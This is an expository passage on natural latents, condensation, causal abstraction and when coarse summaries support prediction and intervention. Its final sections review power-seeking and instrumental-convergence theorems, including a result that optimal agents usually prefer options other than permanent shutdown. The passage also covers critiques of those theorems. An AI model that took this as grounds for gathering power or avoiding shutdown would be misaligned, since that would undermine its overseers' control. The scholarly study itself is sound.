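The bias is an exact mediator, because the two batches are independent given the bias. The majority result of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. This error is about the size to expect. Since 1,000 flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, the second batch leaves serious doubt only if the bias is that close to one half. This has a probability of about 6%, and the uncertainty is then close to one bit.

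The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority result. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers the limit to 0.058 bits, because the error for the first batch is zero. The actual uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.041 bits, so the theorem's limit holds but is rather loose.

The majority result is not a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and they still share about 2.9 bits given the majority result of the first batch. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time will almost always both give a majority of heads, but they produce very different batches.

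The exact frequency of heads in a long series of flips doesn't work either. *Natural Latents: The Math* discusses the same problem for a die. Someone who knows the exact frequencies and all the rolls but one can work out the missing roll by counting, so the rolls are not independent given the frequencies. A slightly blurred estimate avoids this problem because it hides the exact counts while still showing the bias well enough to predict other rolls.

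### When there is nothing to share

An exact natural latent exists only if Y₁ and Y₂ each determine some common quantity and are independent given that quantity. Many pairs of variables fail this test, including two single flips of Carol's coin. The flips match with probability 2/3, so they share 0.082 bits of information. They are independent given the coin's bias, but a single flip doesn't determine the bias.

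A small error is not enough to show that a latent is interesting. Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that two trivial latents are always available. A latent that never varies is perfectly redundant, and its mediation error is I(Y₁; Y₂). A latent that copies Y₁ is a perfect mediator, and its only error is a redundancy error of H(Y₁ | Y₂). Some latent therefore always has an error no larger than the smallest of I(Y₁; Y₂), H(Y₁ | Y₂) and H(Y₂ | Y₁), so a natural latent deserves attention only if its error is well below this limit. For the two flips, the constant latent has an error of only 0.082 bits, but that is all the information the flips share.

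The error bound that Wentworth and Lorell prove grows with the number of observables, so it is loose for 1,000 separate die rolls. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another, which *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* also does.

### A mistake in the approximate theory

The bias of a coin doesn't strictly satisfy the redundancy condition, because no finite number of flips determines it. A weaker, "stochastic" version fits such cases better because it allows Λ to remain uncertain, as long as Y₁ alone and Y₂ alone each give the same probabilities for Λ as the two together. Carol's coin satisfies even this version only approximately, because the second batch always adds about half a bit of information about the bias to what the first batch gave, however long the batches are.

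Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that wherever a good stochastic natural latent exists, there is a deterministic one that is nearly as good. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) presented one step of the proof, which replaces Λ with a new latent sampled from the distribution of Λ given only one of the two parts. The claimed theorem was that the new latent's redundancy error is at most nine times the sum of the original redundancy errors.

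Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that this was false. The proof shrinks all the errors until they are tiny, then uses an approximation for two nearly equal distributions. But this shrinks the probabilities at the same rate, so their ratios don't change, and the approximation is accurate only when those ratios are close to 1. If two probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 become 0.0004 and 0.0001, one is still four times the other. Gillen and Harwood also gave a counterexample to the theorem. In a later family of examples, the ratio of errors can be arbitrarily large, so replacing nine with a larger number wouldn't help.

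Wentworth and Lorell accepted the correction within days and said there was a more than 80% chance of a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory. They then proved a weaker result about changing a distribution to make one redundancy condition hold exactly, then changing it again to impose the other. The total error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution, is at most the sum of the errors from imposing each condition separately.

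A different form of the original claim also holds if error is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. Each error of the new latent is then at most five times the sum of the original errors, including the mediation error. It is unsettled whether this divergence is the right way to measure error for latents.

No one has yet proved, either, that a good stochastic latent always implies a good deterministic one. Harwood reports a numerical search by Gillen in which the total error of the best deterministic latent never seemed to exceed twice that of the best stochastic one. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because in the main family of distributions they plotted, the best deterministic latents were only the two trivial ones, the copy and the constant.

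The theorem that a mediator determines a redundant quantity doesn't depend on the faulty step. Its deterministic form follows from the chain rule.

### Condensation

A set of observables can have a simple structure and still have no exact natural latent. Suppose Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ all contain a random bit c, while only Y₁ and Y₂ also contain another random bit d. A natural latent over all three can't include d, because d can't be recovered from Y₃. But Y₁ and Y₂ are not independent given a latent that omits d, so no exact natural latent exists.

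Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) can include both bits, because it allows a separate latent for each group of observables. Abram Demski introduces the theory in *Condensation* (2025) by contrasting it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which studies how to encode information when all of it has to be encoded. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski explains that compression mixes information together, whereas condensation sorts it so that answering a typical question requires only a small part of it.

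For example, let Y₁ consist of the random bits a and c, and Y₂ of b and c. Someone stores this information in files and must read whole files to answer a question.

| Files | Bits read for Y₁ | Bits read for Y₂ | Bits read for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file with a, b and c | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One file for Y₁, another for Y₂ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Separate files for a, b and c | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last arrangement is at least as good as the others for every question. Its shared file, c, is also the natural latent over Y₁ and Y₂. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* examines such connections between the two theories mathematically.

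Eisenstat's central result is an "objectivity theorem". *Elementary condensation* explains roughly that any two agents who divide the data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes current work on almost perfect arrangements and on a version based on algorithmic information, which measures data by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

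However, a perfect arrangement does not always exist. Suppose the observables are the three bits X, R and X xor R from the first example. Any two of them contain two bits of information, and so do all three together. If we are to read only one bit for each observable and two for each pair, no two observables can share a file. Answering the question about all three then requires reading three bits, one more than the information they contain.

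### The choice of variables

Lang and colleagues object that redundancy depends on how a system is divided into variables. Their example is a pair of particles that either both have positive positions or both have negative ones. To make it exact, suppose both are near +1 or both near −1, with small, independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance. Each particle's position reveals the common sign, so the sign is very nearly a natural latent, and the two positions share almost one bit.

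Physicists often describe the same system by its centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles. The sign can be determined from the centre of mass, while the distance vector depends only on the errors. If the errors are normal and of equal size, these two new variables are independent, so the only natural latent over them is a constant. This is true even though the original pair of variables can be calculated from the new pair, and vice versa.

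Wentworth and Lorell avoid the problem by assuming that Alice and Bob agree on the division. They usually picture Y₁ and Y₂ as separate in space or time, which suggests why observers might agree. A particle's position can be measured at one place, while measuring the centre of mass requires information from both particles. Observers who occupy particular places therefore have a reason to prefer a description in terms of the particles' positions.

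This reply works best for gases and gears, and less well for concepts such as "illegal", which one reader of Wentworth's 2022 essay described as useful but without a clear location. Another reader raised a similar problem with "pencil", which Wentworth treats as a good abstraction because many separate objects provide information about pencils in general. A list of variables in which each one is a pencil assumes that someone has already picked out the pencils. Lang and colleagues allow that practical cases may have one intuitively right choice of variables, but they consider this speculative and know of no good theory for finding it.

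### Observers with different instruments

Two observers may assign different probabilities to the same variables. A person with a thermometer and a pressure gauge can summarize a gas in a few numbers. For someone who could measure every molecule, those numbers would leave out much of the information useful for predicting the next few collisions. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) uses a related argument against Wentworth's hypothesis that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same summaries. Resampling also depends on the observer, because the redrawn values come from that observer's probabilities.

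Wentworth accepts that a summary depends on what an observer can distinguish, but he denies that this makes the choice of summary arbitrary. Because of chaos, observers with very different instruments end up with the same summary of a gas. Even if errors only doubled with each collision, instruments ten billion times more precise would extend a forecast by only 33 collisions, which a molecule in ordinary air goes through in roughly five billionths of a second. To forecast anything later than that, both observers can use little beyond the same few quantities. Observers can also build new instruments. People can't see infrared light, but with a thermal camera they can track the same temperatures as an animal that senses heat.

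The reply is strong for gases but weaker for a chain whose flip rates are spread smoothly, because each improvement in an observer's instruments lets the observer detect a few more details.

Lang and colleagues review evidence from animals and artificial neural networks and find it mixed. Neurons that respond to edges at a particular angle exist in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques. These neurons form pinwheel patterns in the visual cortex of some mammals but not others. Image-recognition networks often develop similar internal features, but in one study, networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations of a mathematical task. Agreement between today's networks is also limited evidence about very different observers, because most of these networks learn from photographs and text that people made with human senses and instruments.

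## What changes when someone acts on the variable

The observers in the previous sections only watch X. A person can also set X to a chosen value, by flipping a switch or opening a valve, and the result may differ from what usually follows when X takes that value on its own. A summary that is good enough for prediction can therefore be wrong for planning.

### Seeing and setting

On the garden path, the season influences both the sprinkler and the rain. Someone who finds the sprinkler running can infer that it is probably the dry season and that rain is therefore unlikely. But if they turn the sprinkler on themselves, they learn nothing about the season, because the season did not cause the sprinkler to run.

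Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when someone observes that X = x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability when someone sets X to x from outside the model. A causal model has an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its causes and chance. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, treat an intervention on X as replacing X's equation with X = x and leaving the others unchanged. In the graph, this deletes only the arrows into X.

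Real actions often change more than the variable they target. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) suggest that an action counts as an intervention on a treatment only if it changes the treatment in the intended way without changing how the outcome depends on it. Touching a transistor with a soldering iron changes its voltage, but if it also melts the wire to the next component, the result doesn't show what the voltage does.

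A summary f(X) is a causal summary for Y if P(Y | do(X = x)) is the same for all states x with the same f(x). The smallest causal summary groups the states of X by their effects on Y, while the smallest predictive summary groups them by the forecasts of Y based on them. If Y does not influence X, and nothing influences both, observing X = x and setting X to x give the same probabilities for Y, so the two groupings coincide. Otherwise, either grouping can separate states that the other merges.

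### A barometer and a thermostat

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) uses a barometer to show that a good predictor need not be a cause. For a numerical example, suppose that air pressure is low on half of all days, that a storm follows on 60% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, and that the barometer is right 90% of the time.

| Reading | Chance of a storm if someone sees the reading | Chance of a storm if someone moves the needle |
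|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 35% |
| High | 15% | 35% |

A predictive summary for the storm has to keep the barometer reading, whereas a causal summary can discard it. A causal summary for a different effect, such as whether someone packs an umbrella, may have to keep the reading, because, as Chalupka and colleagues point out, seeing it may well cause the person to pack one.

The Markov blanket works for interventions too. If Z consists of X's parents, children and co-parents, then for any Y outside the blanket

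P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | z) · P(z | do(X = x))

provided that every state z the intervention can produce also occurs sometimes without it. The reason is that X appears only in its own factor of the joint distribution and in those of its children. All the other variables in these factors belong to the blanket, so once z is known, they have no bearing on Y. Compared with the formula for prediction, only the response of the blanket has changed. The barometer's blanket is the air pressure. A low reading is evidence of low pressure, but moving the needle leaves the pressure as it was.

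A causal summary can also need detail that a predictive summary discards. Suppose X always equals a hidden variable U, and Y = X − U. Then Y is always 0, so observing X doesn't help predict it, but setting X independently of U changes Y. A perfect thermostat works this way. Let U be the number of degrees the house would otherwise fall below the target, and X the number of degrees the heating adds. The temperature never leaves the target, so an observer would find no relationship between it and the heating. But if U is 5 or 10 with equal probability, holding the heating at 10 makes the house 5 degrees too warm half the time.

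Control this tight isn't necessary. Suppose half the patients with a disease have a severe form, and doctors give a drug to 75% of severe cases and 25% of mild ones.

| Chance of recovery | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 60% | 80% |
| Severe cases | 20% | 40% |
| Patients who happened to receive or not receive it | 50% | 50% |
| If someone decides for all patients | 40% | 60% |

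The drug helps everyone, but the treated patients were sicker to begin with, so treatment predicts nothing about recovery.

Chalupka and colleagues state a theorem that would make such cases negligible. They claim that, among distributions with a given set of predictive classes, almost all have causal classes that merge predictive classes and never divide one. One experiment per predictive class would then be enough to find the effect of every state in it. The theorem is false as stated, and the drug is a counterexample. Someone could change most of the numbers slightly, then adjust one recovery rate so that treated and untreated patients again recover equally often. The drug would still help, so the exceptions are not negligible. The proof assumes that a tie between two states with different effects is an unlikely coincidence, but fixing the predictive classes already fixes the tie. A weaker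 version, which does not fix the predictive classes in advance, is correct, but it offers little reassurance because almost all distributions have no exact ties of any kind.

An exact tie in real data may still be better evidence of no effect than of effects that cancel perfectly. This reasoning fails for thermostats and other control systems, because their purpose is to make effects cancel.

### Acting in two places

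Someone who wants to predict from X and act on it needs a summary that meets both conditions. *Public Static What is Abstraction* treats both predictive and causal questions as queries that a simplified model should answer. In *Why is abstraction useful?*, Wentworth adds that a summary used for planning must keep working when someone also intervenes on distant variables.

His example is again the drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with the highway and the rough time of arrival as the summary of the first part. Planning the rest means comparing routes through Los Angeles, and each route is an intervention on variables far from San Francisco. The summary has to be right for all of them. In symbols, let Y be the distant variables, S any subset of them and s any values for that subset. For every state x with f(x) = c, Wentworth requires

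P(Y | do(f(X) = c), do(S = s)) = P(Y | do(X = x), do(S = s))

Here do(f(X) = c) means setting X to any state whose summary is c. For example, a driver can decide to reach the highway by noon and choose the streets later, but that decision has a definite result only if the choice of streets makes no difference.

This is stronger than the basic condition. Suppose one route to the highway passes a shop that sells passes for a Los Angeles toll road the driver doesn't normally use. As long as the driver keeps to the usual roads, stopping at the shop has no effect on the rest of the trip, so a causal summary can leave the stop out. Once the driver considers the toll road, the summary has to include the stop.

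If the summary must also support prediction, Wentworth adds the same equation with X observed instead of set, again under every intervention on S. Even if a summary satisfies both equations, observing X is still not equivalent to setting it. In the barometer example, the summary would keep the reading, but its user would still need to know whether someone had moved the needle.

### The same total from different mixtures

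Total cholesterol is a summary that fails the causal test. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who find that high cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend lowering it. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The example uses these invented risks:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
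|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL is high in 40%, independently of each other. Among people who already have a medium total, the risk is therefore about 61%, compared with 48% in the whole population. This is a good prediction for those people, but setting someone's total to medium could reduce their risk to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on which mixture the treatment produces. Similarly, setting the total to 200 has no definite result, because 200 could be mostly LDL or contain a lot of HDL.

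A randomized trial would not reveal the problem. If the trial drug always produced high HDL and low LDL, the researchers would measure a risk of 10% and might attribute it to the medium total cholesterol. A different drug that reached the same total could produce a risk of 80%. Spirtes and Scheines consider it more honest to report the whole range, to put probabilities on the possible mixtures, or to answer "can't tell".

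In their second version of the example, both mixtures with a medium total give a risk of 30%, so setting the total has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on another disease whose risk is 20% when HDL is low and 90% when HDL is high. Whether a summary is causal therefore depends on the effect in question, just as whether it is sufficient for prediction depends on the choice of Y. Dong's definition of a well-defined intervention, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, also depends on the effect. It requires the effect of interest to be well defined and the intervention to be a suitable means of identifying it.

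One way to get a single answer is to decide how the hidden detail will vary. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, interpret an intervention on a coarse variable as a random choice among the detailed interventions it could stand for. In their example, there are two cheap insurance plans, one that pays 90% of claims and one that pays 10%. One company sells the good plan to 80% of its cheap-plan customers, while its competitor sells it to only 20%. If "buy a cheap plan" means a plan drawn in these proportions, the chance of payment is 74% at the first company and 26% at its competitor. These figures describe customers who choose as existing customers do, not someone who can read the small print and choose the plan that pays 90%.

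Even the direction of cause and effect can depend on the hidden details. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) considers two pairs of variables, in which X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂. Let X̄ be the average of X₁ and X₂, and Ȳ the average of Y₁ and Y₂. Someone who can adjust only X₁ and Y₁ will find that changing X̄ changes Ȳ but not the reverse, while someone who can adjust only X₂ and Y₂ will find the opposite. According to the paper, the direction of causation between such averages depends on which actions are available, as well as on the system.

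### Matching a detailed model to a coarse one

The theory of causal abstraction extends these conditions from one variable to whole models. A coarse model represents a detailed one if two routes to a coarse outcome agree:

```
detailed intervention  ──→  detailed outcome
          │                         │
          ↓                         ↓
 coarse intervention   ──→   coarse outcome
```

One way to find the coarse outcome of an intervention is to carry out the intervention in the detailed model and then summarize the result. The other is to translate the intervention into coarse terms and use the coarse model to predict the outcome.

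Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the members of each group respond alike to two advertisements. The coarse model keeps the advertisements but replaces the individual votes with the number of votes in favour in each group, and the overall total with the winner. To predict the effect of running the first advertisement, a campaign manager can simulate every voter and count the votes, or use the coarse model directly. Both methods should give the same probabilities. Changing only voter 3's vote has no clear counterpart in the coarse model, so the theory includes a list of allowed interventions.

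An earlier definition, by Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017, let the modeller choose separately how to translate states and how to translate interventions. Beckers and Halpern found this too permissive. In one of their examples, X₂ copies X₁ in one model, while the two are independent in another. If the only interventions set X₁ in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second, each model counts as a representation of the other, even though X₁ influences X₂ only in the first.

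Their remedy is to let the map between states determine the map between interventions. A detailed intervention corresponds to a coarse one if the detailed states it allows, once summarized, are exactly the coarse states that the coarse intervention allows. For example, suppose the detailed model contains an object's mass, height and speed, and the coarse model contains its potential and kinetic energy. Setting the mass to two kilograms still allows every combination of energies, since the height and speed could be anything, so the corresponding coarse intervention is to do nothing. But changing the mass while leaving the height and speed alone usually changes the energies, so intervening and then summarizing gives a different result from summarizing and then doing nothing. The coarse model works only if the allowed interventions set mass, height and speed together.

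An average passes the test when its parts have equal influence. If Y = 3X₁ + 3X₂, then Y is six times the average of X₁ and X₂, so it doesn't matter which of them someone changes to reach a given average. If Y = 3X₁ + 5X₂, the value of Y at that average depends on which one they change. Total cholesterol fails because one of its two parts raises the risk and the other lowers it.

Exact agreement is rare outside such examples. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) note in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* that even the ideal gas law only approximates the behaviour of real gases. They also discuss a coarse model that other researchers learned from detailed maps of wind and sea temperature. The model captured El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, but did not predict the temperatures perfectly.

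The natural measure of error is the distance between the results of the two routes. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) takes the largest distance over all choices of which variables to set and which to observe. In the first cholesterol example, a coarse model must give a single risk for "set the total to medium". The best compromise is 45%, which is 35 percentage points too high for one mixture and 35 too low for the other. An average error could be much smaller if nearly everyone reached a medium total in the same way, but it would hide the danger of the unusual treatment.

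*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) measures the error separately for each coarse intervention. In the cholesterol example, all of the error would appear when the total is set to medium, because the low and high totals each come from only one mixture.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) uses the two-route condition to learn coarse models without supervision. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) restates the theory in terms of category theory, the mathematics of maps between structures, and leaves approximate agreement to future work. Several definitions remain in use, and Zennaro (2022) reviews their differences in *Abstraction between structural causal models*.

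Xia and Bareinboim stress that people who compress data usually assume that states with the same summary have the same effects, but can rarely check this because they don't have the true detailed model. The assumption fails whenever the compression discards a detail that affects downstream variables.

### Detail that is irrelevant once the coarse variables are fixed

Philosophers have reached a similar condition by asking when a coarse explanation is good enough. In an example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. The card's exact shade affects the pigeon, since it wouldn't peck at a blue card, but changing the shade makes no difference as long as the card stays red.

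Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, calls this conditional irrelevance. Details are irrelevant to an effect, conditional on some coarse variables, when three things are true:

- Changing the coarse variables can change the effect.
- Changing the details can also change the effect.
- Once an intervention has fixed the coarse variables, no further change in the details that is compatible with them changes the effect.

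The last condition serves the same purpose as the definition of a causal summary. It concerns interventions, so a correlation like the one between barometers and storms is not enough to meet it. It is also much stronger than the observation that different detailed states can realize the same coarse state. For example, two mixtures of cholesterol can have the same total but affect the heart differently.

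Woodward claims only that "red" explains the peck no worse than a complete list of shades and responses would. The list adds only distinctions that make no difference to when the pigeon pecks. Being no worse is enough to justify using the coarse explanation when nobody can compile the list.

Whether suitable coarse variables exist depends on the world, not on a scientist's need for a simple explanation. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) also treats the existence of coarse causes as an empirical question, and allows that the coarsest accurate description of a cause may be barely simpler than the detailed one. This is the causal version of the problem with the Telephone Theorem, which doesn't limit how large the surviving summary can be.

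Woodward acknowledges that complete irrelevance may be uncommon. Even for a gas, temperature and the other thermodynamic variables make the motions of the molecules only nearly irrelevant to its large-scale behaviour. *Autonomy generalised* extends his account to partial cases, in which only some details still matter. For example, fixing total cholesterol leaves the balance of HDL and LDL relevant to heart disease, but once a doctor has fixed the amounts of both, the positions of individual molecules in the blood make no practical difference.

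## Goals about distant things and indifference to hidden detail

Wentworth's second proposition is that an agent with only distant goals is indifferent between states of X with the same f(X). This follows in two lines if f(X) is a causal summary. The proposition's assumptions are less certain, and so is the conclusion Wentworth drew from it about competition between agents.

### Utility and indifference

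A utility function u gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a delivered parcel has utility 10 and a lost one has utility 0, using a courier who delivers 90% of parcels has an expected utility of 9. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, follows the standard practice of treating an instrumentally rational agent as one that always chooses an action with the highest expected utility.

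Suppose u depends only on a distant variable Y. The expected utility of setting X to x is then

EU(x) = Σ u(y) · P(y | do(X = x))

On the right-hand side, x appears only in the probabilities. If f(X) is a causal summary for Y, two states with the same f(x) give the same probability to every y, so they have the same expected utility. If 0.93 volts and 0.97 volts give the same chance of a 7 on the screen, an agent that cares only about the screen is indifferent between them.

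The result also holds for agents that don't maximize expected utility. An agent that hates risk, or considers only the worst possible outcome, is indifferent too, as long as it ranks its choices by the probabilities of distant outcomes.

Alexander Turner objected that Wentworth had put the point too strongly, because an agent that gives every outcome the same utility cares about neither X nor f(X). Turner proposed adding "if it cares at all". Less extreme cases are common. For example, someone who only wants the screen to show an odd number doesn't mind if a transistor changes a 7 to a 5.

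However, if the smallest causal summary separates two states, some set of distant outcomes is more likely after one state than after the other, and an agent that wants exactly those outcomes will prefer the state that makes them more likely. The smallest causal summary therefore separates two states exactly when an agent with some possible goal about Y would prefer one state to the other.

### What the result assumes

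The derivation needs four assumptions:

- The agent has no concern for X or its surroundings. Someone who wants the right answer on the screen and also a cool processor may prefer the lower voltage.
- f(X) is a causal summary. Two treatments that produce the same total cholesterol can have opposite effects on the heart, so a patient shouldn't be indifferent between them.
- The details have no cost of their own. The energy a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so 0.97 volts takes about 9% more than 0.93.
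- The agent's action affects Y only through X. A technician who changes a voltage by opening the case may also void the warranty.

When one of the last three fails, the modeller can often repair the result by keeping more detail in the summary. For example, if the electricity bill is part of Y, a causal summary has to distinguish the two voltages. The agent is still indifferent between states with the same f(X), but fewer states now share a value.

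The formula uses do(X = x) because the agent sets X. An evidential decision maker uses P(Y | X = x) instead, and so judges an act by what it would be evidence for. In the barometer example, the chance of a storm is 55% after someone sees a low reading and 15% after a high one. If a storm does 100 units of damage, a simple evidential calculation values moving the needle from low to high at 40 units, even though moving it doesn't change the weather and so is worth nothing. A more careful evidential decision maker would take into account that it had moved the needle itself, and would normally also conclude that moving it is worth nothing.

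The drug example leads to the opposite mistake. The drug helps everyone, but treated and untreated patients recovered equally often, so the simple evidential calculation implies indifference about taking it.

### What a faint detail can be worth

Two states with the same f(X) rarely have exactly the same effects. The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. The difference in expected utility between two states then has a limit:

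|EU(x) − EU(x′)| ≤ (highest utility − lowest utility) · TV

To turn one distribution into the other, we must move a total probability of TV from some outcomes to others. Each unit of probability moved can change expected utility by at most the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes.

In the chain where each layer flips a fine bit with probability 0.2, the distance equals the correlation between the original bit and its copy. The last column of the table assumes a utility range of 1,000.

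| Layers | Bits left about the fine bit | Total variation distance | Most that can be at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.6 | 600 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.078 | 78 |
| 10 | 0.00003 | 0.006 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.000000001 | 0.00004 | 0.04 |

An agent that assigns utility 1,000 to one value of the distant bit and 0 to the other reaches the limit in every row. At ten layers, it should be willing to give up as much as 6 units of utility to set the fine bit, even though an observer there can barely do better than chance at guessing that bit, and the agent may never be able to detect the effect of its choice.

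Information also falls faster than the possible difference in utility. Once the correlation is small, each layer passes on about 36% of the information but 60% of that difference. A summary that loses a negligible number of bits may therefore still lose something valuable. With a utility range of a million units, the fine bit would be worth up to 6,000 units at ten layers.

An agent has a reason to prefer one setting of a detail only if it knows which setting helps. In chaotic systems, the effects of a detail can be large, but agents who don't know the other details can't tell which setting is better, so they are indifferent. For example, nobody has a reason to prefer one wingbeat of a butterfly to another.

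### Resources

In his 2012 account of instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a convergent means as one that makes success more likely across a wide range of goals and situations. Staying alive is the usual example, because a dead agent can achieve very little.

Wentworth suggested that the loss of detail with distance might explain this convergence. His example was a strategy game like StarCraft, in which players gather materials, build armies and fight over a map. Given enough time, a player can move any unit anywhere and replace any building, so what the player can do an hour later depends on the quantity of materials and hardly at all on exact positions. In his account, resources are the part of the present situation that determines which actions are available much later, so players with different long-term plans will compete for the same few quantities.

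He hoped that this would also solve a problem with coherence theorems. These theorems show that an agent that never wastes resources behaves as if it were maximizing some utility function. Waste has to be measured in something agents can always use more of, such as money, and it is hard to identify such a resource without already knowing what agents want. *Distributed Decisions* proposes looking for the small set of variables through which nearby things influence distant ones. An agent that throws away control over these variables does worse than it could at almost any distant goal. But the proposal relies on the set being small, which the Telephone Theorem doesn't guarantee.

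### Turner's measure of power

Wentworth connected his account with a formal measure of power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. It counts a reward one step later as worth only γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

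V is the largest total reward the agent can get from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for already being there, and E averages over possible reward functions. The factor in front turns the total into a kind of average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With three choices, it is 3/4.

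In Wentworth's terms, X is the present state and f(X) describes the options that state leaves for the distant future. He expected power to increase with these options, and he expected agents to seek states that offer more of them.

Turner and colleagues prove a result of this kind. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room and settle in one of two places. If every ranking of these three final states by reward is equally likely, the best state is in the room two times out of three. More generally, if one part of the environment contains a copy of another part's options, at least as many ways of distributing the rewards favour entering the first part as the second. The theorem requires that the agent can't reach either part by some other route.

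Without such conditions, the state with more power may be the less popular choice. Turner illustrates this with a choice of careers:

```
  start ──→ college ───────→ career A or career B
    │          ↑
    │          │
    └────→ trade school ───→ career C
```

Trade school leaves all three careers open and has a power of 3/4, while college leaves two open and has a power of 2/3. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, two thirds of goals favour going straight to college, because trade school would only be a detour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal counterexample with the same numbers. Wentworth's expectation that agents seek the state with the most options therefore does not always hold.

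Later theorems cover some agents that don't act optimally and some that learn their own goals, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). Wentworth's main complaint, however, was that Turner's model treats the state of the world as a single object without parts, which makes it hard to represent resources or two agents competing for them. He preferred a causal graph, where one can ask which nearby variables affect distant ones. Turner agreed that his theorems needed a companion theory of this kind.

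Another reader argued that the results depend on how the modeller describes the states. If each state includes a complete log of the agent's past actions, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, even though the physics is unchanged. If the same number of actions is also always available, every state has equally many possible futures, and with independent random rewards all states have equal power. This result comes from goals that reward arbitrary log entries. A goal about distant things can't depend on the log unless the log itself has distant effects, so Wentworth's assumption about goals rules out many of these goals.

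### Wanting control of the same variable

Suppose a sluice gate controls the flow of a river, and nothing far downstream depends on how the water swirls around the gate. Two millers want a strong flow, a camper on the bank wants a weak one, and an astronomer doesn't care how strong it is. None of them has a reason to care about the swirls. A shared f(X), here the strength of the flow, determines which variable agents might compete over, but not whether they want the same value or will compete at all.

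Competition for a resource also requires that having more of it helps with most goals and that one agent's gain is another's loss. Money and energy often meet both conditions, but Tarsney shows that one agent's gain in power need not be another's loss. If a group of friends orders a pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's choice of toppings, each has complete power over the order without having to take it from anyone else.

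Tarsney describes a situation by its set of available lotteries, the probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent could bring about by following some plan. We can use this to make Wentworth's summary more exact, by letting f(X) be the set of lotteries over distant outcomes available from X. Two states with the same set are then equally good for every expected utility maximizer whose goals concern only those outcomes.

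He considers an agent with a random utility function that doesn't favour or exclude any outcome in advance. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose the first. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then there may be no general answer about which the agent is more likely to choose.

Suppose an agent has two options and there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

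| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it favours one |
|---|---|---|
| Content with any outcome but one | 100% | 92% |
| Content with only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please chooses the first option, and one that is hard to please chooses the second. Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Predictions based on power are more reliable when an agent could gain the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would make that ability attractive, unless the agent's prospects are already very good or gaining it requires a large sacrifice.

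### Criticism of the power-seeking theorems

Tarsney was partly replying to sceptics. Dmitri Gallow had argued that some means are convergent but power isn't one of them, and Thorstad had raised five challenges to the leading theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney concluded that the idea of convergence on power contains "a non-trivial grain of truth", but didn't claim that real agents' goals resemble random ones.

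Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes means that would help with many goals from means that many agents will pursue. Money would help most people, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and the welfare of others. They care how they get the money as well as how much they have, so the assumption that an agent doesn't care about X or its surroundings fails for them.

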